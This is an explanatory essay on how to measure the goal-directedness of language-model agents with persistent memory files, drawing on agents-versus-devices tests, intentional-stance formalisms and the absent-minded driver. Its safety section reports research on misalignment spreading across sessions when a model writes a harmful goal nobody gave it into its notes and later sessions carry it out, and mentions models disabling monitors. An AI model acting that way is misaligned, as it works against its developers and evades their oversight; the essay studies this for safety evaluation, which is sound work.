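# Measuring the goal-directedness of an AI agent together with its external memory

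## What the agent and its external memory are, and three ways to draw the boundary

An AI agent built on a language model is a program that takes the text the model produces, carries out any commands in it (run a search, send an email, change a file), and returns the results to the model as new input. Many such agents also have an external memory, which consists of notes or files outside the trained network that persist between working sessions and that the model can read and usually write. Goal-directedness is the degree to which one can explain or predict a system's behaviour by supposing that it pursues a goal. Researchers have several ways of measuring it, all of which assume some choice of which parts make up the system. When an agent has an external memory, more than one choice is reasonable, and the score can depend on which one the researcher makes.

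A small company rents computers in the cloud. On Monday the owner tells an agent to keep the monthly bill under $500, and the model writes this goal in a file, goals.txt. On Tuesday a new session starts with nothing from Monday except the file. The owner, who is no longer thinking about the bill, asks the agent to archive the morning's usage report. The model reads goals.txt, sees in the report that one machine has sat idle all night, and shuts it down.

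The goal of keeping the bill down is hard to attribute to the file, the model or the owner alone. The file does nothing by itself. The same model with an empty file would presumably have archived the report and left the machine running, and with a file that contained "keep every machine on until Friday's launch" it would have left the idle machine on deliberately. The owner had the goal on Monday but took no part in Tuesday's decision. The natural answer is that the model and the file have the goal together, but that could mean the model plus the file as it stood on Tuesday morning, or it could also include the whole process by which the model keeps rewriting the file.

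### The read-act-write loop

It helps to name the parts. For session number t:

- oₜ is the external observation, whatever arrives from the outside world (the owner's request, the usage report).
- mₜ is the content of the store when the session starts, and rₜ is the memory read, the portion of that content which enters the model's input.
- yₜ is the model's output, which has two components: an external action aₜ (shut down the machine) and a memory write wₜ (add a line to goals.txt). Either can be empty.
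- mₜ₊₁ is the updated store, which the next session will find.

The model itself is a policy π, a rule that turns inputs into probabilities of outputs. One turn of the loop is then:

rₜ = R(mₜ)

(aₜ, wₜ) ~ π( · | oₜ, rₜ)

mₜ₊₁ = U(mₜ, wₜ)

R is the reading procedure, U is the updating procedure, and the middle line means that the model samples its action and its write from the probabilities that π assigns. π has no index t because the trained network is the same on both days. On Monday the goal is in o₁ and the store is empty. On Tuesday the goal is no longer in the observation and reaches the model through r₂.

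R and U belong to the harness, the ordinary software around the model. According to Anthropic's *Memory tool* documentation, Claude models only request file operations, and the developer's application executes them. In a typical session, the model requests a view of the memory directory, the application returns a list of files, and the model requests one of them before starting the task. Each read therefore results from an earlier output, and one session contains many turns of a smaller loop, which the notation above compresses into one. The interface also adds a standing instruction to check the memory directory before doing anything else and to assume that the context could vanish at any moment. The habit of consulting the notes therefore comes at least partly from the harness, so a two-way split between model and memory is a little too simple.

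The set-up is older than language models. *Learning Policies with External Memory*, a paper on reinforcement learning (training systems by reward), describes an agent as a set of memory bits plus a learner that takes the observation and those bits as input. In one task the agent needs only a single bit, which works like a minimal goals.txt. The agent sets the bit on observing "Unload", moves right while the bit is set and no "Load" appears, and clears it on observing "Load".

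The notes can be false. *The act of remembering* (2020), a later study in the same tradition, points out that an agent with freely writable bits can change them regardless of what has happened, and so change what it believes its present situation to be. Likewise, a model could write down a goal on Monday that nobody gave it, and on Tuesday it would have no independent record to check the note against.

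### Weights, context window and store

Information about a goal can be in the weights, the context window or the store. These three differ in how long they last and in who can change them.

The weights are the numbers inside the network that training sets. They change only when somebody trains the model further, for instance by fine-tuning it on more data. Nothing the agent does during Monday's session changes them, and every customer's sessions with that version of the model use the same weights.

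The context window is the text a model can draw on while it generates a response, including the response itself. Anthropic's *Context windows* likens it to working memory. The newest Claude models can take in a million tokens (words or fragments of words), according to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*. The user, the harness, whoever wrote a web page the agent opens, and the model itself can all change the context window by adding text to the session. Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, which documents the company's hosted agents, says that any state an agent has built up is lost when the session ends unless the developer attaches a memory store.

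The store outlives the session, and current products fill it in different ways. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has instruction files that people write and "auto memory" files that the model writes. At the start of each conversation, the harness loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index file, whichever limit comes first, and the model opens the more detailed files if it needs them. R(m) can therefore be much smaller than m, and a goal in the store might never reach the model. The files stay until the user or the model edits or deletes them. Anthropic describes them as context that the model is not guaranteed to follow, so a line in a file only shifts the probabilities in π.

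OpenAI's *Memories* explains that in Codex, the company's equivalent, a background process turns earlier conversations into memory files after the conversations have been idle for a while. Users can turn the reading and the generating of memories on and off separately, and they can choose which model extracts the memories. One model might therefore write the notes and another act on them, in which case U would contain a second policy.

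The simple loop assumes that everything the agent carries over from one session to the next passes through the store. The *Memory overview* for OpenClaw, another agent that keeps its notes in plain text files, makes the same claim about that agent. It says that the model remembers what the system has saved to disk and that "there is no hidden state". Developers also deliberately put goals in the store. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, says that memory modules arose because language-model agents are stateless, and that memory reduces drift over long tasks by supplying persistent, explicit, high-level goals.

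### The three boundaries

Drawing a boundary means deciding which parts count as the agent and which as its environment. In practice, this fixes what counts as input, output and internal state. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) describes a bounded agent in corresponding terms, as a set of observations, a set of actions, a set of internal states, and a rule that gives the probability of each action for a given state and observation.

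| Boundary | Input | Output | Internal state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | oₜ and rₜ | aₜ and wₜ | none that outlasts the session |
| Model with fixed memory | oₜ | aₜ | one memory content m, held constant |
| Model with changing memory | oₜ | aₜ | mₜ, which U rewrites |

**Model alone** puts the store in the environment. Reading goals.txt is an observation, like reading the usage report, and writing to it is an action, like shutting down a machine. Martin and colleagues give an everyday example of memory kept in the world, in which a reader folds the corner of a page so she can later find where she stopped. The policy under this boundary is π(a, w | o, r). A text file holds many bits, so counting writes as actions makes the set of possible actions much bigger. *Learning Policies with External Memory* notes that if an agent sets L memory bits at the same time as it acts, this multiplies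 the number of possible actions by 2 to the power L.

**Model with fixed memory** takes one particular content m inside and freezes it. The policy becomes

π_m(a | o) = Σ_w π(a, w | o, R(m))

where the sum runs over every possible write, since under this boundary no write has any effect. One model yields a whole family of agents, one for each m. Anthropic's hosted agents come close to offering this as a setting, because a developer can attach a store as read-only and the file system will then reject writes. With an ordinary writable store the experimenter has to do the freezing, for example by restoring the same saved version before each trial.

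**Model with changing memory** takes in the store and the updating as well. Only dealings with the outside world remain as input and output, and behaviour on one day can depend on what happened on earlier days. For the two-day case, with both days' observations given and a starting content m₁,

P(a₂ | o₁, o₂) = Σ_w π(w | o₁, R(m₁)) · π(a₂ | o₂, R(U(m₁, w)))

The first factor is the probability of Monday's write, and the second is the probability of Tuesday's action given the resulting store. Monday's instruction can affect Tuesday's action only through w.

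The three boundaries give different accounts of the cloud bill. If the agent is the model alone, it follows the same rule on both days, writing a note when it sees the instruction and carrying out a shutdown when it sees the note. Its goal, if it has one, is presumably general, such as acting on the instructions in view. If the agent is the model with fixed memory, there are two agents, one with an empty file and one with the $500 line, and only the second has a goal concerning the bill. If the memory can change, there is a single agent, which learned something on Monday and acted on it on Tuesday.

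The three boundaries also classify tampering differently. Suppose a colleague opens goals.txt on Monday night and changes $500 to $5,000. If the agent is the model alone, the colleague has changed its environment. If the agent is the model plus a fixed memory, the colleague has replaced it with another agent. If the agent is the model plus a changing memory, the colleague has altered its state by a route that is neither an observation nor an action. In practice, people can edit Anthropic's memory stores directly, and several sessions can share one store, so another agent's writes can change it too. An analyst can then either widen the boundary to include all the writers or treat their edits as outside disturbances.

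Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that any measurement of agency is relative to a frame of reference, which includes the boundary. Philosophers have long debated whether there is a correct boundary, by asking whether a notebook can be part of its owner's mind.

### Why the choice matters for safety

Safety tests often run a model in many fresh sessions and observe what it does. Suppose it misbehaves in 2 sessions out of 100, and the two incidents are unrelated. A tester might reasonably conclude that the model has no stable harmful aim. Some researchers worry that the model could still pursue a harmful aim across sessions in deployment, if it writes the aim down in one bad session and takes it up in later ones.

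Suppose, for illustration, that each session independently has a 2% chance of leaving such a note. The chance that at least one of the first 100 sessions leaves one is then 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. If the model followed the note in every later session, a rare fault of the model alone would have become a constant trait of the model with changing memory. Both assumptions are extreme. The model may ignore, correct or report such notes in later sessions, and people may delete them.

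Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that spread during deployment, through memory files and other channels, is the most plausible near-term route to an AI that consistently works against its developers. The post calls this quite unlikely for current systems because they are still poor at stealth and long-term planning. *Towards deployment time misalignment continuation evals* suggests that misalignment might be partly a property of the state that model instances pass to one another, which is close to saying that the model alone could be the wrong thing to test. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) deliberately prompted an agent to misbehave in one session and found that a later session sometimes carried out a harmful goal left in the notes, though nobody had given the later session that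 goal. This finding shows that such transfer can happen, but not how often an unprompted model would start it.

### Ideas that the measures share

Most work on measuring goal-directedness goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which predicts a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. He contrasts it with the physical stance, which predicts from physical properties, and the design stance, which predicts from how the system was designed to work. To predict Tuesday's shutdown from the physical stance, we would need to know the currents in the data centre. From the design stance, we would start with the harness code, which loads a file and executes commands. From the intentional stance, we would need only to say that the system wants to keep the bill under $500 and believes the machine is idle. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024)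 write in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* that, on Dennett's view, we are justified in ascribing goals when doing so is useful for predicting behaviour.

The word "useful" is needed because the stance is otherwise too easy to take. Abel and colleagues observe that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° fits the goal "set the temperature to 20°", and that one can credit a rock with the goal of rolling down a hill. These descriptions predict correctly, but no better than simpler ones such as "it always outputs 20°". A goal is worth ascribing when it predicts behavior better than the simpler alternatives do. Because that improvement can be small or large, many researchers treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree.

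MacDermott and colleagues illustrate degrees of goal-directedness with a mouse that has cheese to its left or right with equal probability. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese seems more goal-directed than one that does so 80% of the time, and both seem more so than one that picks a side at random. The usual measure of randomness is entropy, −Σ p log p, where p runs over the probabilities of the possible actions. The natural logarithm gives entropy in nats. A fair choice between two options has an entropy of 0.69 nats, an 80–20 choice has 0.50, and a choice made with certainty has 0.

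Entropy depends on what the observer knows. Suppose that on half of all Tuesdays goals.txt contains the $500 line and the agent turns the machine off, and on the other half it contains the launch line and the agent leaves the machine on. The action has an entropy of 0 nats for somebody who has read the file, but 0.69 nats, the same as a coin toss, for somebody who sees only the owner's request and the usage report.

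The last shared tool is the causal graph, a diagram with a node for each variable and an arrow wherever one variable directly influences another. A simplified graph of the example is G → F → A, where G is Monday's instruction, F is the file, and A is Tuesday's action. The probability of any combination of values is then P(G) · P(F | G) · P(A | F). To intervene is to set a variable's value from outside instead of observing it, and blanking the file is written do(F = blank). This intervention removes the factor P(F | G), because Monday's instruction no longer determines the file, and leaves P(G) · P(A | F = blank).

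Finding the file already blank would be evidence that the owner gave no instruction on Monday, whereas blanking it oneself reveals nothing about Monday and so isolates the file's effect on what happens on Tuesday. If the shutdown disappears when an experimenter changes only the file, then the file was one of the causes of the shutdown. That alone doesn't make the file part of whatever has the goal, because the usage report would pass the same test and nobody counts it as part of the agent.

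## Testing whether behaviour is better explained as an agent or as a device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, showed how to calculate whether a system is better described by a goal or by something simpler. They describe the system either as a device, which is a rule that maps inputs to outputs, or as an agent, which is a utility function (a numerical score for how well things are going) plus the assumption that the system picks outputs to make the score high. An observer works out how probable the system's observed outputs are under each description, then uses Bayes' rule to get the probability that the system is an agent.

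Examples from Dennett motivate this approach. A working thermostat is a borderline case because the mechanical description, "heat when the room is too cold", is about as simple as the goal-based one, "keep the room near the set temperature". AlphaGo's policy network, part of a go-playing program, only reacts to the board. But a mechanical description of it is a huge list of weights, while "it wants to win at go" is very short.

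Orseau and colleagues' method starts from a "clearly identified system" with known inputs and outputs, so evaluators have to choose the system's boundary first.

### The two mixtures

Let x stand for all the inputs in a trajectory and y for all the outputs. For the model alone, x includes what it reads from memory and y includes what it writes to memory.

The observer doesn't know which device or which goal is the right one, so each hypothesis is a mixture, a weighted average over many candidates:

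M_d(y | x) = Σ_d w_d · d(y | x)

M_g(y | x) = Σ_u w_u · π_u(y | x)

Here d(y | x) is the probability that device d would produce the observed outputs, and π_u(y | x) is the same thing for an agent with utility function u. The weights w are the observer's prior beliefs and sum to 1 within each mixture. Orseau and colleagues give the two mixtures a prior probability of ½ each, so the halves cancel and

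P(agent | x, y) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

There is no third hypothesis. A system that fits both descriptions badly still gets two probabilities that add up to 1.

Agents make mistakes, and the method allows for this with an ε-greedy policy. If k of the n available actions are best for the goal, the agent takes each of those with probability (1 − ε)/k and each of the others with probability ε/(n − k). Orseau and colleagues then average over all values of ε from 0 to 1. In the simplest case, with two actions of which exactly one is best, the average comes to

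π_u(y | x) = 1 / [(T + 1) · C(T, T⁺)]

where T is the number of steps, T⁺ is the number of steps on which the system took the best action, and C(T, T⁺) is the number of ways of choosing T⁺ steps out of T.

This is a crude model of error because it assigns the same probability to every wrong action. A language model that misreads the same line of its notes every morning will keep making the same mistake.

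### The grid-world experiments

Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right through a walled grid containing four coloured balloons. They gave equal weight to four possible goals, one for each balloon, and used the full map to calculate the best action for each goal.

The devices had much less to go on. They could react only to the kind of cell ahead (wall, empty, or one of the four balloons) and to the last action. That gives 24 contexts with four possible actions in each, so there are 4²⁴ deterministic rules, or about 280 trillion. The mixture also covers devices that act partly at random, and it reduces to a product with one factor per context. For a context that comes up T_c times, in which the system takes action i on T_i occasions, the factor is

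(n − 1)! · Π_i T_i! / (T_c + n − 1)!

If there are two actions and the system makes the same choice all T_c times it encounters context c, the device model assigns those choices a probability of 1/(T_c + 1). Each context therefore lowers the device model's overall probability by a separate factor, whereas a single goal covers all the contexts.

The table gives −ln of the probability that each mixture assigned to the trajectory. Lower values are better, and each nat of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

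| Trajectory | Device cost | Agent cost | Classed as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps (36 would do) | 83.53 | 72.04 | agent |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | device |
| Heads for magenta, then goes to green instead | 64.49 | 30.30 | agent |
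| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | device (92%) |

The results match intuition, including for the inefficient route to the blue balloon. For the random walk, however, the figure of 92% means only that the device mixture did less badly than the agent mixture. Both did slightly worse than guessing evenly among the four actions, which gives a loss of 100 · ln 4, or 138.6 nats, over 100 steps.

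The change of balloon in the fifth row counts as agent behaviour only because Orseau and colleagues let the agent change its goal. When they required a single goal throughout, the cost of the agent explanation rose to 92.14 and the device explanation was the better one.

### Moving the note across the boundary

The cloud-computing agent can be scored in the same way. The figures below are calculated from the formulas above and don't come from an experiment.

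In one example, the usage report shows one idle machine on each of 20 Tuesdays. On the first ten, goals.txt contains the $500 line and the machine is shut down. On the last ten, the file contains the launch line and the machine stays on. The observer considers two goals, a low bill and a running machine, and gives them equal weight.

If the agent is the model alone, the note is an input, and "do what the note says" is an ordinary input-output rule. The device has two contexts, one for each note, and in each it behaves the same way ten times out of ten. The device hypothesis gives this behaviour a probability of 1/11 · 1/11, which is a negative log probability of 4.80 nats. Each of the two goals fits only half of the Tuesdays, and the negative log probability under the agent mixture is 15.17 nats. The observer concludes that the model is almost certainly a device.

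If the note is inside the agent, the observer sees the same report every week followed by two different actions. Explaining this behaviour as a device that can react only to the report now takes 15.17 nats, the same as explaining it as an agent. Moving the note has made the device explanation much worse and left the agent explanation unchanged.

| Note | What the observer allows | Device cost | Agent cost | P(agent) |
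|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside | two goals | 4.80 | 15.17 | 0.003% |
| Outside | a third goal, "follow the note" | 4.80 | 4.14 | 66% |
| Inside | devices that react to the report | 15.17 | 15.17 | 50% |
| Inside | devices that also react to the last action | 7.70 | 15.17 | 0.06% |

The second and fourth rows keep the boundary fixed but change which goals or devices are considered. Both changes are reasonable, and both alter the result substantially. Adding "follow the note" to the list of goals changes the result from almost certainly a device to probably an agent. Letting devices react to the last action, as they could in the grid world, shifts the result towards a device, because the rule "do what you did last week" is right on all but one of the Tuesdays after the first.

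The third row also depends on when the observer started watching. In the general definition, a device's rule can use the entire history of inputs and outputs. If the record goes back to the Mondays when the owner gave the instructions, those instructions are in x even though the note is inside the agent. A device that acts on the latest instruction would then do about as well as one that reads the note. The longer record wouldn't help if the model wrote a goal that nobody gave it, because nothing in the external record would correspond to the note.

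With the memory fixed, the observer sees only the ten Tuesdays with the $500 line and ten shutdowns. The device and agent mixtures both assign this a probability of 1/11, so they tie again. The goal of a low bill helps explain the behaviour only when it covers a variety of situations. Suppose the observer runs 40 sessions with the same frozen note and eight kinds of report, five sessions of each. Four kinds show an idle machine, which the agent always shuts down, and four show a busy one, which it always leaves on because restarting it would cost more. A device with a separate context for each kind of report has a log loss of 14.3 nats. The goal of a low bill has a log loss of about 4.4 nats, and the probability of an agent is over 99.9%. But if the device can group the reports into idle and busy, its log loss falls to 6.1 nats and the probability of an agent falls to 84%.

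So the test can classify the model alone as a device and the same model with a fixed note as an agent. A "device" result for the model alone isn't much reassurance about safety either, since a model that faithfully carries out any harmful goal it finds in its notes could get that result.

Counting writes as outputs creates another difficulty, which the example avoids by scoring only the shutdowns. Under the model-alone boundary, both mixtures must also predict the text that the model writes to the file. Neither "keep the bill low" nor a simple reaction rule helps much in predicting the wording of a note, and a long note could easily contribute more to the total score than all the external actions together.

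### Choosing the priors

Hand-picked lists of goals and contexts are a weak point. Orseau and colleagues consider the more principled option of including every computable device and giving each a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. They note that one of these programs is an interpreter that takes a utility function and works out the best actions, so any agent can be rewritten as a device by adding the interpreter's fixed length to the program. The agent hypothesis can therefore never lead the device hypothesis by more than that length, however long the observer watches.

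They suggest a speed prior, which also penalises programs for taking a long time to run. Planning is slow, so this prior heavily penalises a device program that imitates an agent by planning. The agent hypothesis isn't penalised for its planning time, however, so everything may start to look like an agent. To correct this, they suggest penalising goals more heavily, for example with a weight of 2^(−2ℓ) in place of 2^(−ℓ). The choice of weight seems rather arbitrary, and it matters more when the memory is counted as part of the agent. Both mixtures take the inputs as given, so a note outside the agent adds nothing to the description length of either hypothesis. If the note is inside, each hypothesis has to contain the relevant content in some form. "Keep the monthly bill under $500" is 32 characters, or 256 bits at eight bits per character before any compression, and the heavier penalty would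 count those bits twice for a goal containing that text.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, point out that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small grid worlds. Their variant avoids summing over goals. They generate some policies by choosing rewards at random and finding near-optimal behaviour for them, and others by choosing actions at random. They then train a classifier to distinguish the two groups and use its odds as the score. This is easier to compute, but the researcher's method of sampling rewards takes the place of the prior.

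### The cost of changing goals

To handle the trajectory that switched from one balloon to another, Orseau and colleagues used a switching prior from *Context Tree Switching* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2011), a paper on data compression. The prior averages over every possible sequence of goals. Under this prior, the agent changes goal at step t with probability 1/(t + 1).

This makes it possible to measure the effect of forgetting. For example, two systems might each run for ten sessions of ten steps, with four possible goals. The first has no notes and takes up a different goal in each session, so its goal changes at steps 10, 20, ..., 90. The second writes its goal down and keeps it for all 100 steps.

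If each switch picks evenly among the other three goals, the probability of changing to one particular goal at step t is 1/(3(t + 1)). Keeping the current goal is 3t times as probable. Over the nine changes, the extra cost is

log₂(30 · 60 · 90 · … · 270) = log₂(3⁹ · 10⁹ · 9!) ≈ 63 bits

One bit is a factor of two, or 0.69 nats. The difference is again calculated from the definition, not measured. Picking evenly among the other goals is the rule Veness and colleagues use. Orseau and colleagues simplify it by redrawing from all four goals, so a "switch" can land on the current goal. The difference is then about 66 bits.

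The system without notes may still be better explained as an agent than as a device. Suppose exactly one of four actions is best at every step and both systems always take it. Encoding the actions by guessing uniformly would take 2 bits a step, or 200 bits in all. Encoding the sequence of goals takes about 9 bits for the system with notes (2 to specify the first goal and 6.6 to specify that it never changes) and about 71 for the system without. Both are far better than guessing, though mistakes would narrow the gap. The notes add 63 bits to the agent explanation's margin over the best device explanation, which could decide the result if the device explanations do well.

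The result also depends on whether the note counts as part of the system. Suppose the owner of a third system replaces its note before every session. If the note is part of the system, the system's goal changes nine times and it incurs the 63-bit penalty for switching. But if the note is outside the system and "follow the note" is on the list of goals, the system has the same goal throughout and incurs no penalty.

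The switching prior doesn't fit agents that work in sessions very well. A change adds 4.9 bits at step 10 and 8.1 bits at step 90, so the prior treats the system as less likely to change the longer it runs. A model that starts each session afresh has no such tendency, and the observer usually knows when the sessions begin. For the system without notes, a more natural hypothesis is that it draws one of the four goals at random at the start of each session, which takes 2 bits a session, or 20 in total. Seeing the same goal in all ten sessions would then favour a single lasting goal over fresh draws by 18 bits. That would be good evidence that something preserves the goal, but it could be the notes, the weights, or an owner who gives the same instruction every morning.

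Later methods for finding changes of goal treat the timing differently. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for the explanation with the fewest changes of reward. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) instead lets the changes depend on the past, using a small recurrent network (one that keeps a running summary of past inputs). In one test, a simulated traveller gives up on its destination with a probability that rises by 15 percentage points each time it hits a barrier, up to 90%. The network tracked the hidden count of hits and recovered the traveller's two sets of rewards more accurately than a method whose switches depend only on the current goal.

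An agent with notes could easily behave like that traveller, for example by recording each failed attempt and changing its plan after the third. The switching prior would penalise this change as though it were random. However, Sheng and colleagues assume that the system is pursuing rewards, so their method can identify its current goal but can't determine whether its behaviour is better explained as that of a device.

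### Objections to scoring by compression

A score in bits is also the length of a message that would encode the behaviour, so the method in effect compares how much each description compresses the behaviour. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) raise two problems with this.

First, compression can't work when there are very few possible behaviours. If a system makes a single yes-or-no decision, its policy already has a very short description, and no goal can shorten it further. In the ten identical shutdowns above, for example, the device and agent explanations tied exactly. Many tests of language models come down to one such decision, such as whether the model disables the monitor, and repeating the test with the same input doesn't help. The 40 sessions avoided this problem because their reports varied, which gave the goal something to compress.

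Their second objection is that the method considers only what the system actually does, so it can count accidental optimality as evidence of agency. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is optimal for reducing the flow of water, but nobody would call it an agent. The same problem can arise with notes. Suppose goals.txt contains no goal, only the command "shut down machine 7 at 8 a.m.", and machine 7 happens to be idle then every day. The agent's actions will be ideal for keeping the bill down. Kenton and colleagues propose asking instead whether the system would adapt if its actions had different effects.

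This objection is strongest when the observer can't choose the inputs. An experimenter can, and testing the system on a single morning when machine 7 is busy would begin to distinguish the command from the goal. But the formula doesn't specify which inputs to try, and it gives a confident answer even when the informative ones haven't been tested.

A more basic doubt is whether agents and devices are distinct kinds of system. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) prove that every system can be interpreted as having goals and beliefs, though the interpretation may be trivial. In a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), they observe that the test of Orseau and colleagues assumes well-defined classes of agents and non-agents from the outset. This objection weakens the test less than it might seem to, because Orseau and colleagues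 also hold that every physical system can be described as either an agent or a device. They present the test's result as a subjective probability that reflects the observer's background knowledge.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude more broadly that such scores indicate how well a formal model fits a system and can't be objective measurements of it. One of their reasons is that goals come in different degrees of detail. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. The cloud agent's goal is ambiguous in the same way. As long as goals.txt keeps its $500 line, "keep the bill under $500" and "follow goals.txt" lead to the same actions, so further observation can't distinguish between them until somebody edits the file.

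## Which beliefs and goals can be attributed when memory is missing

When two goals predict the same actions, as "keep the bill under $500" and "follow goals.txt" do, an observer can try to work out which is more probable. McGregor and colleagues instead accept that several descriptions will usually fit, and ask which sets of beliefs and goals are consistent with everything a system would do. The answer depends partly on how much the system can remember.

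### Transducers and imaginary worlds

Their framework represents a system as a transducer, a rule linking inputs to outputs one step at a time. A transducer gives a probability for each possible next output. After it produces an output and receives an input, it becomes another transducer, which may behave differently. Before the owner's Monday instruction, the cloud agent and its store form a system that would leave an idle machine running, and afterwards they form one that would shut it down. The transducer doesn't specify where inside the system the change took place.

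The results below apply to an observer who knows the whole transducer, including how the system would respond to inputs it has never received. No real evaluator knows that much, so the results are about what even unlimited testing could establish.

To attribute a mental state to a system, the observer describes an imaginary world, which McGregor and colleagues call a teleo-environment. This world receives the system's actions and returns the system's inputs. At every step it also produces a signal, either "success" or "nothing", which the system can't see. The attributed goal is to make success happen at least once, and the attributed beliefs are the rules by which the imaginary world responds. These rules can be very different from the real world's, since a system can have false beliefs.

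Let σ be the system inside the chosen boundary, ε the imaginary world, and V(σ, ε) the probability that success happens at least once when the two interact. The attribution is permissible if σ is optimal for ε:

V(σ, ε) ≥ V(σ′, ε) for every other system σ′

### Why nearly every system passes

Every system meets this condition for some imaginary world. One example is what McGregor and colleagues call the doom environment, where success never happens. All systems do equally badly there, so every system, even a rock, is optimal. The attribution is permissible but useless, because it doesn't favour any behaviour over another.

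Requiring σ to be the only optimal system excludes such cases, because the attributed beliefs and goal then fully determine what σ does. McGregor and colleagues prove that a system has this property if and only if it is deterministic, meaning that it never chooses at random.

The proof treats random and deterministic systems separately. A system that chooses at random is equivalent to a weighted mixture of other systems, so its chance of success is the weighted average of theirs. At least one of them must do as well as the average, so the random system can't be the only optimal one. For a deterministic system σ, McGregor and colleagues construct a world in which only σ is optimal. This world gives a ¾ chance of success at every step for as long as the system does exactly what σ would do, and turns into the doom environment at the first deviation. σ eventually succeeds with certainty, while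 any other system has some chance of deviating before it has succeeded.

This construction attributes an absurd belief, which amounts to "I must do precisely what I am about to do, or all is lost". McGregor and colleagues doubt that this belief would ever usefully explain a real agent. They call the theorem a kind of no-go result because it is a problem for tests that try to recognise agents by their behaviour, such as that of Orseau and colleagues.

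The theorem has two consequences for language-model agents that McGregor and colleagues don't draw. A model normally samples its output at random, so it isn't uniquely optimal for anything. If the developer changes one setting so that the model always produces the most probable text, it becomes uniquely optimal for some world, though the change hardly makes it more goal-directed.

Moving the boundary can have the same effect. Suppose a coin toss decides each week whether goals.txt contains the $500 line or the launch line, and the system obeys whichever line is there. Its behavior is deterministic if the file is treated as an input, but random if the file is treated as part of the agent and the edits go unrecorded.

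### Updating beliefs after each step

The beliefs an observer attributes to a system should change sensibly over time. The usual standard is Bayesian filtering, which updates a probability distribution over the current state of the world after every observation. McGregor and colleagues prove that a version of this, which they call value-laden filtering, always works for a system that is optimal among all possible systems. If σ is optimal for ε, then after one step the new σ is optimal for an updated ε. The update takes account of the action, the input, and the assumption that success has not happened yet.

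The extra assumption is needed even though the agent may already have succeeded, as an example with the same structure as one of theirs shows. An agent must get a warning to the owner at least once, and it never receives a receipt. There is a 90% chance that the email system works all week and a 10% chance that it is down all week. A text message gets through half the time. After sending an email on Monday, the agent should send a text on Tuesday. If email works, the owner already has the warning, so Tuesday's choice matters only if email is down, and then only a text can help. Two emails succeed with probability 0.9, and an email followed by a text with probability 0.95. Without the extra assumption, ordinary Bayesian reasoning would favor a second email, because it has a 90% chance of arriving and a text only 50%.

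Ordinary filtering also gives the right answer if the observer attributes to the agent a model of a slightly different world, in which success can happen only once. In that world, a second email can't achieve anything, and a text has a 5% chance of producing the first and only success. McGregor and colleagues prove that the observer can always make this replacement.

On either account, the agent can choose correctly on Tuesday only if something records that it sent an email on Monday.

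### The absent-minded driver

In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) analyse a decision maker with no such record. A man in a bar is planning his drive home along a motorway. Leaving at the first junction takes him into a disastrous area (payoff 0), leaving at the second takes him home (payoff 4), and if he never leaves, he spends the night in a motel (payoff 1). The junctions look identical to him, and he knows that when he reaches one, he won't remember whether he has already passed another.

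Piccione and Rubinstein mention another reading of such problems, by the mathematician J. R. Isbell, in which the decision maker is an organisation whose members share the same interests, act at different times and communicate badly. One model running in many sessions without a memory store would fit that description well.

Since the driver can't tell the junctions apart, he must use the same probability p of continuing at both. His expected payoff is

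4 · p(1 − p) + 1 · p² = 4p − 3p²

If he always exits he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. Tossing a coin at each junction gives an expected payoff of 1.25. The highest expected payoff is 4/3, which he gets by continuing with probability p = 2/3 at each junction.

What he should believe at a junction is a puzzle. Under this plan he reaches the first junction on every trip and the second on two trips out of three, so the probability that he is at the first is 1/(1 + 2/3), or 3/5. If he recalculates the best p with that belief, he gets 1/3 instead of 2/3, so he wants to change his plan although he has learned nothing and his preferences are the same.

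Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that planning and acting involve different considerations but are not inconsistent. *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* argues that one should formulate such problems so that a person never meets the same decision point twice on one route. Piccione and Rubinstein themselves show that the conflict disappears if the driver treats his behaviour at the other junction as fixed. Exiting and continuing are then both worth 8/5 to him, so he has no reason to abandon the plan. They find this assumption reasonable but not universally valid.

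A note would remove the difficulty, whoever is right. Piccione and Rubinstein assume the driver has no external memory aids, so the note is an addition to their problem. A driver with a one-bit note, initially blank, gets home every time by following the rule "if the note is blank, mark it and continue; if it is marked, exit".

| System | Behaviour | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Driver without a note | continues with probability 2/3 at each junction | 4/3 |
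| Driver with a changing note | continues, then exits | 4 |
| Driver with the note frozen blank | always continues | 1 |
| Driver with the note frozen as marked | always exits | 0 |

Freezing the note makes this driver do worse than one who never had a note, because his rule relies on the note changing. An experimenter who restores the same saved memory before every trial could make an agent look incompetent in the same way.

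### What can be attributed to each driver

McGregor and colleagues analyse their own example of a driver, whose only aim is to take the second exit. A driver without memory who takes each exit with probability p succeeds with probability p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1/2. They show that this random policy is uniquely optimal among systems without memory, and that value-laden filtering fails for it.

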